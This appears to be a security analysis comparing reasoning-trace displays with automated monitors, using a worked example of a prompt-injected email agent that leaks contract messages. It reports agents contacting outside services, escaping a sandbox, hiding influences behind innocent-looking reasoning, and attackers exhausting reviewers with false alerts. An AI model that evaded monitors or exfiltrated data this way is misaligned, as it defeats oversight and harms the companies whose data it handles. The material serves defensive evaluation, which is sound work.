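*AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, a METR post (Rein, 2026), links to OpenAI's report on an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behavior within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run did not end until about two and a half hours after that. For the stolen contract messages, even 15 minutes would be too long unless the software had held the email.

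Evidence on alert quality is more anecdotal. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that false alarms from deception monitors hadn't been a big bottleneck on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. That is encouraging, but coding runs differ from office email, and a company with fewer specialists than OpenAI to investigate alerts might find the same number of false alarms unmanageable.

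OpenAI doesn't rely on monitoring alone. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists it alongside restricted environments and safeguards that block actions.

### When the reasoning looks innocent

A monitor that reads the trace relies on the same text as the manager, so it can't find evidence that the model never wrote. Monitoring can also fail when an agent's reasoning is the main clue to a problem and looks harmless, as Brodsky reported in Science News in September 2026 (*Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*). The email agent's explanation that it is "processing this invoice" could reassure a monitor much as it reassures the manager. The action log would be a useful second source here because it would show the outside address.

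Duzan and Stickland measured how much detection depends on whether the model writes about what actually influenced its choice. They gave seven reasoning models tasks such as choosing a flight, rating a job candidate or picking a code library, and added an irrelevant detail that changed the model's choice. The user either mentioned the detail in passing or told the model to act on it without saying so. A monitor based on GPT-5 then looked for the influence in the trace.

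With the direct instruction, the monitor detected 60% to 94% of the changed choices, depending on the task type, because the models tended to write about the instruction despite being told to hide it. With the passing remark, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower for two of the four task types and 11 points lower for a third. In the traces, the models often attributed the choice to ordinary factors such as price. The monitor's scores for passing remarks ranged from 0.16 to 0.81 on OpenAI's combined score, which also counts false alarms.

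The monitor had the advantage of being told exactly which detail to look for. For the Claude models, however, it had access only to summaries of the reasoning, as a company's own monitor would.

Detection in everyday choices fell from 16% to 5% when the researchers gave the models routine developer instructions to concentrate on practical factors, but the irrelevant details still affected the choices. A company that adds a similar instruction to focus its agent might lose evidence without making the agent less biased. When the models had to combine several facts to see why the detail mattered, the monitor caught 51% of the changed choices in the same kind of task, up from 12%.

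An injection is usually a direct instruction, which suggests it would be easier to detect than a passing remark. But the direct instructions in this experiment came from the user. An email agent could also do what a supplier wants without being told to, for example by treating an invoice as urgent because of how the supplier describes it. A monitor looking for planted instructions would probably miss that.

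The choice of test attacks can make a monitor look much better than it is. UK AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the researchers generated them. Companies rarely have many real attacks to test with, so they and their vendors have to make some up. A buyer who is given a monitor's miss rate should ask how the vendor produced the test attacks.

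## How do user display and automated monitoring compare in one company?

Under one plausible set of assumptions, employees watching their agents' reasoning would stop about 2 of 50 hijackings a month, while an automated monitor would flag about 40. But a flag stops a hijacking only if software pauses the agent's action and a reviewer then rejects it. If the reviewer were as careless as the tired testers in Anthropic's experiment, the monitor would stop only slightly more hijackings than employees would.

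### People and software judging the same actions

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, also included an automated check. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, a language model that approves or blocks actions before they run. The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). The published figures are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

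| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so using both checks would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943. If the two checks had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116. Some commands were probably harder than others for both the testers and the classifier to recognize as dangerous.

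The experiment didn't measure false alarms, but Anthropic reports in its earlier post on auto mode that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls sampled from its employees' sessions. The classifier also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In an outside stress test, auto mode missed 115 of 142 risky actions (81%), according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* The test used tasks such as cleaning up old code branches, with instructions that varied in specificity.

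No attacker had planted any of these commands. To test injection, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attack scenarios ten times each, with no human comparison group. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19% of the time when it had full access, and 5.8% of the time when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. No attacks on Claude models succeeded with auto mode on, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so this result is weak evidence about the classifier.

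Careful experts still do better than software. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeJudge*, had five professional penetration testers, whose job is to find security holes by attacking systems, judge 4,897 tool calls by security agents. The tasks tempted agents to go beyond what the user had allowed, for example by attacking a computer that was off limits. Eight language models judged the same calls. The study scored everyone with a measure that combines precision and detection rate:

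F1 = 2 × precision × detection rate ÷ (precision + detection rate)

Individual experts averaged 0.78 when measured against the majority judgment of their colleagues. The best model, the open-weight GLM-5.2, scored 0.66. It caught 86% of the violations, but nearly half of its flags were false alarms. The experts knew what to look for, so their score is a better guide to how a trained reviewer would perform than to how a busy manager would.

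The experts could always read the agents' reasoning too, while the models judged the calls both with and without it. GLM-5.2 scored 0.64 when it saw only the user's request and the tool calls. Adding the reasoning and the full tool results raised its score to 0.66 and nearly doubled the cost, to about $6 per thousand calls. The reasoning may have added little because whether a call was allowed depended mainly on its target.

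In *AutoRAS* (2026), language models agreed with people on 95% to 97% of judgments about which kinds of failure had occurred in 100 agent runs. The study treated the people's judgments as correct, so it doesn't show whether the models or the people were more accurate.

### A month of the email agent

Suppose about 1,200 managers each run the email agent twice every working day, or about 50,000 runs a month. In 50 of those runs, a planted instruction makes the agent send contract messages to someone outside the company. Every number in the middle column below is an assumption.

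| Input | Assumption | Closest measurement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs a month | 50,000 | None, but a company can count its own |
| Hijacked runs a month | 50 | None |
| Trace shows a sign | 60% | Two models from early 2025 mentioned a hint they had used 25% and 39% of the time |
| Manager looks | 20% | 17% of Android users paid attention to permission lists |
| Manager recognizes the attack | 50% | About 40% to 65% for agents' ordinary errors, 9% to 25% for hijacked agents |
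| Manager acts in time | 70% | None |
| Monitor's detection rate | 80% | 83% of overreaching actions and 89% of dangerous commands for Anthropic's classifier |
| Monitor's false-alarm rate | 1% of harmless runs | 0.4% of harmless actions for the same classifier |
| Time to review an alert | 5 minutes | None |
| Time to read a trace | 1 minute | Nearly 8 minutes for a full trace covering 31 messages, at normal reading speed |

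The assumptions about managers are fairly generous, especially the 50% for recognition.

The display stops a hijacking only if four steps all succeed. Multiplying their probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.042, so the display stops 4.2% of the hijackings. The monitor flags 80% of the hijacked runs and 1% of the other 49,950 runs. The last column repeats the calculation with a tenth as many attacks.

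| Result per month | 50 hijacked runs | 5 hijacked runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hijackings that the display stops | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| Hijackings that the monitor flags | 40 | 4 |
| Harmless runs that the monitor flags | 500 | 500 |
| Precision of the alerts | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Time spent reviewing alerts | 45 hours | 42 hours |

With 5 hijackings a month, the display would stop one about every five months. The monitor would still catch most of them, but reviewers would spend more than ten hours on alerts for each real attack.

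If the managers spent a minute on every trace, they would need about 833 hours a month, roughly the working time of five full-time employees. If they read the assumed 20% of traces, they would spend about 167 hours, nearly four times as long as the alert reviewers, and stop two hijackings.

The 1% false-alarm rate is probably the most optimistic assumption about the monitor. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, on recorded AgentDojo runs. It reads the user's request and the agent's tool calls but not their results. The researchers ran it on two language models, and its false-alarm rate was 3.8% with one and 17.3% with the other. Applied to the 50,000 runs, their measurements would give:

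| Monitor | Hijackings flagged, out of 50 | Harmless runs flagged | Precision | Review time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As assumed above | 40 | 500 | 7.4% | 45 hours |
| AlignmentCheck on Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 44 | 1,900 | 2.3% | 162 hours |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 | 45 | 8,640 | 0.5% | 724 hours |

With the Llama model, reviewing the alerts would take nearly as long as spending a minute on every trace. A company that bought a monitor for its 90% detection rate might not discover this until the alerts arrived. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) reports the same problem for software that screens incoming text. The better of two detectors had a precision of 89% when one input in ten was an attack, but 7% when one in 1,000 was.

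Vendors may also quote false alarms per action instead of per run. In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a monitor set to a 5% false-alarm rate per tool call raised at least one flag in 59% of runs. The email agent's 31-message run takes 64 calls. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call, about 23% of harmless runs would contain a flag if flags occurred at random. If the monitor checked only the two outgoing messages, that share would drop below 1%, and the monitor would still check the message that sent the stolen contract.

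### What would have to change for the display to win

No single improvement would let the display match the monitor, which stops 40 hijackings a month. If every manager looked at every trace, the display would stop about 10 a month instead of 2. If managers instead recognized every attack they saw, it would stop 4. Even perfect managers couldn't stop more than 30, because the traces of the other 20 show no sign of the attack. To match the monitor, at least 80% of hijackings would have to be visible in the traces, and managers would have to be nearly perfect.

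The monitor loses its lead over the display if it scores runs only after they have finished, as in Abbasi and colleagues' study. It would then flag 40 thefts but stop none, while the display would stop two. To stop a theft, the software has to hold the outgoing message until someone has reviewed the alert.

The reviewer also has to make the right decision. If reviewers correctly block half of the 40 thefts the monitor flagged, the company stops 20. In Li and colleagues' experiment, 15% of the people who saw an alert about the email attack noticed something wrong. If reviewers do only that well, the company stops 6. At the 5% rate of Anthropic's testers late in a session, it stops 2, the same number as with the display.

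### Other differences

| | User display | Automated monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Runs that the manager chooses to watch | Every run, including scheduled ones |
| Speed | Depends on whether the manager is at the screen | Usually seconds, plus any human review |
| Consistency | Varies between people and falls with repetition | Steady, but the same trick may work every time |
| Knowledge of the user's intent | Includes things the manager never wrote down | Limited to the request and the company's rules |
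| Privacy | Managers read their own mail | Another model, and sometimes a reviewer, reads employees' mail |
| Accountability | Usually no record that anyone looked | Can record each decision and the reason for it |

Anthropic's classifier performed equally well throughout long sessions, while the testers got worse. But because the monitor is consistent, an attacker who finds wording that gets past it can send that wording to all 1,200 managers.

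The manager's main advantage is knowing the intent behind the request. In Caldwell and colleagues' study, most models caught almost no violations when they saw only general rules and the proposed action. When they also saw the user's request, they caught 60% to 94%. But a written request doesn't cover everything. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user could immediately say whether they had agreed if the software prompted them.

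Monitoring requires more access to employees' mail than user display does, but perhaps less than companies expect. Anthropic's classifier reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. A reviewer could often start with the recipient and subject line, and open the message only if those looked suspicious.

For accountability, a company needs a record of who or what allowed an action, and showing users a reasoning trace does not create one. In *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer*, Goli (2026), an AI engineer at the bank Capital One, argues that a separate policy layer, rather than the model's own reasoning, should make and record the decision to allow an action. Goli would include the policy version and any human approval in that record.

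### When both rely on the trace

A monitor that read only reasoning traces could catch at most 30 of the 50 hijackings, because the other 20 leave no sign in the trace. To reach the assumed 80% detection rate, which is 40 hijackings, a monitor would have to detect at least 10 from the agent's actions or some other record.

Adding a display to a trace-only monitor would also stop fewer additional hijackings than the managers' overall rate of 4.2% suggests. If the monitor catches 24 of the 30 visible hijackings, it misses the other six and the 20 whose traces contain nothing to notice. The managers could stop only hijackings among those six, and would stop about 0.4 a month. If their failures were independent of the monitor's, they would stop 4.2% of all 26 missed hijackings, or about 1.1 a month.

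That still assumes the monitor and the managers judge visible signs independently, although the same innocent explanation could reassure both.

Anthropic removes the agent's own messages from what the classifier reads, so that the agent's arguments can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because prompt injections usually arrive in them. The classifier did worse on a test of overreaching actions when Anthropic put both back. Anthropic considers monitoring the reasoning a useful complement, because some harmful plans may appear there before any action looks suspicious.

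Controls that use different evidence can still fail on the same cases. Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that the classifier also missed, even though neither relied on a reasoning trace.

### Letting the monitor choose what people review

A company can have the monitor read every run and send only suspicious ones to a trained person. In the worked example, that means about 26 alerts each working day, or roughly two hours of work. About one alert in 13 is a real attack, compared with one run in 1,000 for a manager watching traces. People more often miss things that are rare, so the reviewer has a much better chance of staying attentive. If there were only 5 hijackings a month, though, one alert in 126 would be real.

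Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens when a monitor sends a reviewer too much. The simulation used 125 deliberately difficult actions by a coding agent. Turan assumed that a reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain capacity and then gets less reliable with each review:

reliability = the larger of 0.2 and 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity)

At a reviewer capacity of 25 reviews, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the reviewer had to check every action. The best policy sent the reviewer 64% of the actions and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Both failure rates are high because the actions were hard to judge. Reviewer fatigue was built into the simulation, so the results can't show how quickly real people tire. But they show how a monitor that sends more actions for review can make a company less safe.

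An attacker could exploit this by triggering harmless alerts to wear the reviewer out. In the same simulation, when the monitor escalated 88% of routine actions, a hidden malicious action got through 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. When the monitor escalated 26%, the attacker never succeeded with fewer than about 100 harmless actions.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 result in which sending selected cases to people raised the detection rate by about 15% over reviewing everything, at a 1% false-alarm rate. This was one test of covert misbehavior at one setting, so the improvement could be quite different for injections.

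Anthropic's auto mode requires even less human input. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code resumes prompting the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore causes little disruption, but a hijacked email agent might use the extra attempts to find another way to send the contract. Goli warns against letting an agent quietly treat a blocked request as an instruction to find another route. For outgoing company data, sending the first block straight to a reviewer would be safer.

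The reviewer can also message the manager to ask, "Did you tell the agent to send these contract messages to this address?" The manager can answer in seconds without understanding prompt injection. If the raw trace is available, the reviewer can use it to find out where the instruction came from.

### Controls that work when nobody notices the attack

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack that worked half the time in tests against ChatGPT. The email looked like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring and told the recipient's AI assistant that it was authorized to submit an employee's name and address to a "compliance" system. According to OpenAI, filters that screen incoming text usually miss such well-developed attacks because recognizing one is as hard as recognizing a lie, often without the necessary context.

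OpenAI therefore also looks at what the agent can do if the attack succeeds. An attacker needs a way to influence the agent, which OpenAI calls a source, and a capability that can cause damage, which it calls a sink. The company can restrict the sinks, but it can't remove the source because the email agent has to read mail from strangers.

OpenAI's Safe Url is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url only needs to determine whether private information is about to be sent, not whether the agent has been hijacked. When ChatGPT asks for confirmation, the outcome still depends on the user's judgment.

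A company could protect the email agent in several ways:

- Narrow permissions would let the agent file messages and reply to colleagues but not forward mail outside the company or permanently delete anything.
- Isolation would have the agent process mail from strangers in a separate session that can't open the contract messages, so a hijacked session would have nothing valuable to steal.
- An outbound block in the mail server would refuse to send forwarded messages or attachments to addresses the company hasn't used before.

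If all 50 hijacked runs tried to send contract messages to a new address, a properly enforced outbound block would stop them all. It would also delay some legitimate mail, because companies regularly write to new suppliers, and it would fail if the attacker had taken over a known supplier's account.

The company's outbound block also has to cover every channel that can send data outside. Blocking email but not calendar invitations or shared folders would leave a gap like the one the agent used in the calendar example. OpenAI's enterprise guide recommends testing tools in combination, because access to sensitive data together with any way of sending it outside makes a leak possible.

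The guide also warns that advisory checks, such as a model that reviews actions and recommends escalation, should never be the only protection against actions that must not happen automatically. A trace display is weaker still because it doesn't recommend anything.

Restrictions can fail too, so monitoring is worth having even behind strong ones. Goli recounts that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face used vulnerabilities in an internal package service to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to prevent it. In a separate incident at AISI, monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system through the anonymity network Tor. The alert came from network traffic rather than from anyone reading the agent's reasoning, and the team contained the incident within an hour.

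### Where security practitioners disagree

Sarginson (2026), in *Why human-in-the-loop authorization is essential for securing AI agents*, argues that securing agents requires human authorization that a company can verify. *RSA 2026*, from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, describes an emerging model in which an agent must get a person's cryptographic signature before any high-risk operation, such as a financial transfer. The company can then prove that someone approved the action, but not that they reviewed it carefully.

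Others think human review can't keep up. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) says companies will soon deploy agents by the thousands. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* criticizes relying on human approval but also stresses that Anthropic's classifier missed about one dangerous action in six. SC Media's *Black Hat* quotes Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity endorsing "least agency", a variant of the old security rule of giving each user only the access they need.

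These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different numbers of decisions. A person can carefully review a few unusual transfers a day but not thousands of routine actions. IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) reports that security leaders at the August conference wanted human oversight together with task-specific permissions, monitoring and audit trails. Human approval of a specific, risky action fits into that combination, and is a very different job from watching a reasoning trace scroll past.

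Many companies would have trouble acting on a warning from any source. In a preview of ISACA's 2026 poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system during a security incident.
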